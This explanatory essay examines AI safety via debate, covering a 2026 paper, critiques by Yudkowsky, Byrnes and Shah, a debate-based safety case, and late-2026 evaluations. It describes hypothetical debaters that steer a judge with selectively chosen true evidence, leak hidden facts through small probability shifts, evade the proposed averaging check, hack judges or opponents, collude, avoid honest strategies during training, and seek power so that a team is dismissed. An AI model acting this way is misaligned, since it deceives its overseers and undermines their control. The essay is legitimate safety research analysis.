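An AI can influence what happens later without lying or winning a wrong verdict, because the judge remembers the arguments after the debate ends. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of two AIs debating whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this can prove it in many ways, so it can pick true evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but also forms an opinion about blame, which nobody debated.

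In their model, a debater has a task objective $\Phi$, such as its chance of winning, and a hidden objective $\Psi$. It chooses its strategy to maximise the average value of

$$\Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

as long as its average $\Phi$ stays at or above some acceptable level $\gamma$. The number $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on the hidden objective. If only one argument could win, the debater would have no freedom to pursue $\Psi$. With many winning arguments, it can choose the one that serves $\Psi$ best.

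Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search problem that fits the billing logs well. Suppose the manager asks for one log entry that shows Repair A failing, and any of 40 entries would be a correct answer. She knows that 30 of them involve one kind of payment and 10 involve another, but not whether card payments or bank transfers have the 30. If the AI picks at random, it will show her a card entry 75% of the time when cards are the bigger problem and 25% of the time when they are not. Seeing a card entry should therefore raise her estimate that cards are the bigger problem from 50% to 75%.

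Now suppose the AI wants her to blame card payments whatever the truth is, so it always shows her a card entry. If she assumes the entry was picked at random, she still moves to 75%. If she treats each entry as a new random pick, she will be over 99% sure after five requests. Every entry is genuine, but if she knew how the AI chose them, she would learn nothing from them about the question and would stay at 50%.

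Confident that card payments are the problem, she might next dismiss the team that looks after them, leaving the AI as the only one who understands that part of the program. The debate would have reached the right verdict about Repair A without covering whether to dismiss the team.

The paper's theorems address a narrower question, which is how much a transcript reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact. They apply to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human judgments are random and the first debater states a probability in every round. The verifier must tolerate small errors because samples are noisy, so a debater can add a small amount $\Delta$ to every probability if the hidden fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false.

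In the least sensitive case, $K = 1$, shifts below 1/2,400 hardly change the debater's chance of winning. A shift of that size would make a fair coin land heads 50.04% of the time, and a single toss would give almost no information about the shift. But over $T$ rounds, the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $\Delta$ is the shift, until it approaches a limit. For a shift of 1/2,400, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds, so information leaks slowly in this case.

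Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over recent rounds as well as single errors. Averaging makes a steady shift easier to detect because random errors mostly cancel. With an average over 256 rounds, a debater that shifts every probability by 1/2,400 wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60%. The verifier has to check more, and catching a shift half as large takes four times as many rounds.

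A debater could avoid this check by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a fixed pattern, which would still carry a message to anyone who knew the pattern. The bridge example also has no average to compute, since each piece of evidence is simply true. Holland and colleagues say only that their fix limits the strategy they studied. They did not test people or language models, so nobody yet knows how far a debater could steer a real judge this way.

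### Winning outside the rules

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that an AI able to solve problems people cannot must be searching through possible strategies, and its search may go beyond those its designers expected. Besides arguing better or selecting its evidence, a debater rewarded for favourable verdicts could manipulate the judge, break into its opponent's computer or alter the record of the verdict. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that superintelligent AIs would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.

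Designers can forbid only the strategies they think of. A beginner can be confident that a chess champion will beat her without being able to predict the champion's moves. If she could predict them all, she could play as well as the champion. She does know which moves are legal in chess, whereas designers have no list of all the actions available to an AI that can write software and talk to people.

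Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that this creates a dilemma for debate in his response to *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a conversation from late 2021. He argued that if the debaters plan how to win, they will probably think of hacking the judge or each other, but if they do not plan, they will not be capable enough to change the world's prospects much.

Byrnes later called that a false choice, because an AI could also try to win within the spirit of the rules. But he still thought that simple debate training would produce a destructive motive more often than not. The reward makes some aspect of winning attractive to the AI. It has no direct bearing on taking over the world, so the AI would be indifferent to doing that unless it helped the AI get something else. Byrnes thinks it probably would help, because an AI with more power could get more of whatever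 it had learned to want from debates.

Shah replied that the best strategy in principle may differ from the one that training finds. He accepted that an AI with unlimited computing power to search for strategies would be fatal, but argued that real AIs have limits and that people can argue skilfully without considering world domination as a way to win. In Shah's hopeful story, developers simply make AIs more capable and train them by debate. The AIs become better than people at alignment research, or help set up stable AI regulation, before they begin to consider such extreme strategies.

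The same distinction applies to equilibrium arguments for honesty. An equilibrium is defined over every available strategy, but training can reward only what the AI actually does. Suppose a debater would stumble on a way to hack the judge once in a million debates, and training lasts for 100,000 debates. The hack then has about a 90% chance of never occurring, and so never being rewarded. This estimate doesn't apply if the debater can work out the hack by reasoning, because it could then succeed on its first attempt. The disagreement is largely about when AIs will start to reason that way.

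Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger added that there is no sharp line between ordinary planning and the dangerous kind. Someone arguing about gun control may consider two or three replies, or a much wider range of ways to get what they want. Limiting an AI's search might make it safer, but would probably make its answers much worse. Another critic objected that people, who plan in the limited way Shah describes, have not solved alignment. Shah agreed that one person reasoning at a human level would not be enough. His account depends on AIs achieving more than people without searching much more widely, and no experiment has shown whether they can.

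Shah described his story as one in which humanity takes a huge, unjustified risk and happens to survive. He put the chance of catastrophe in that story at perhaps 30%, but he called the figure very unstable and also found 50% plausible.

### A safety case for low-stakes work

Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else developers would need. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

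1. The AI has become good at debate.
2. An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. Continued training keeps it from becoming much less honest while in use.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

The second claim requires reliable human judgments, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and what Hilton and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which would show that the AI tries enough of its possible behaviours during training. Without these guarantees, an AI might never try an honest strategy that would have beaten its dishonest one, or might deliberately avoid it so that training could not reinforce it. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, said in the 2026 interview that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution.

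The fourth claim restricts the argument to *low-stakes* settings, where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. If 1% of 10,000 research results are false, the company may be able to find those 100 and use them for further training. But if the AI makes 100 decisions that could each do irreversible harm, the same error rate gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and training afterwards would be too late.

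Knowing whether a setting is low-stakes takes foresight. The manager would have called each of the three changes to her error log low-stakes. Developers who rely on this safety case would therefore need a way to recognise a harmful sequence or ensure that they could undo it.

### Where Irving and Yudkowsky part

Irving and Yudkowsky debated these questions for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

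In the interview with 80,000 Hours, however, Irving agreed with much of the sceptics' case. He accepts *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. He argues that planning means finding useful intermediate goals, and that developers are training AIs hard to do this. He sees no strong reason why an AI that cheats in small ways would hold back if it noticed a chance to do something much larger. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, and he wants developers to slow down now.

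He also doubts that good behaviour will automatically carry over to more capable AIs. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that was fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. His other example is Go, where a program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns bad habits that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a keen amateur, noticed the same tendency in himself when he played too many weak opponents.

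Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether better rules could contain a strong planner. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators leave the chamber and called the vote when those who remained favoured him. A bill with 45 supporters and 51 opponents would pass if seven opponents were out of the room. Irving thinks the trick worked because Johnson had no equally skilled opponent. Such an opponent would have told everyone what was happening, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

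He says the same of Robert Moses, a New York official who gave himself power through clauses he wrote into bills. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. An equally sharp opponent would have pointed them out beforehand. Developers have more control over AIs than the Senate had over Johnson, because they can monitor the AIs closely and intervene throughout training.

This is a serious answer to the worry that people cannot foresee every trick, since the opponent can look for tricks on their behalf. But it works only if the opponent recognises the trick, reveals it and can explain it to the judge in time. Two colluding AIs would not expose each other. A warning about the three changes to the error log would help the manager if it came before the third change, but a warning about a debater that had already taken control of her computers would be useless. The Senate could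 withstand losing a vote or two before changing its rules. But Irving acknowledges that people may get only one attempt with superintelligence, which makes alignment harder than fields where researchers can learn from repeated failures.

Irving's other hope is that alignment does not have to be exact. He does not expect people to be able to specify exactly what a superintelligence should want before it is too late to matter, so he thinks humanity will fail if alignment requires that much precision. But AIs increasingly help to train later AIs, and an AI that is nearly good might correct some of the errors in its successor.

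Whether such a process improves or gets worse depends on how much error each generation passes on. Suppose the first AI departs from what people want by 0.2 on some scale. If each generation halves the error, it falls below 0.01 after five generations. If each increases it by 20%, it reaches about 0.5. Irving does not claim to know which case is closer to the truth, and he warns that hope does not imply a high probability of success. Yudkowsky predicts that existing institutions will not manage it.

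Experiments on today's models cannot settle this question. Irving says that when models debate, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens of points. We can learn little from such short exchanges about a debater that could prepare its last argument a hundred turns in advance.

### How things stood in late 2026

Existing models have also had limited ability to carry out a harmful plan. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found that the company's risk report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. It was also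 not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's reasoning implies that the main protection, limited capability, could weaken as models get better at planning.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) is a November interview with another author of the original debate proposal. Christiano says that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find a solution themselves as progress accelerates. People would then have to decide whether to trust an AI's plan for controlling AI, possibly without being able to follow it to the end.
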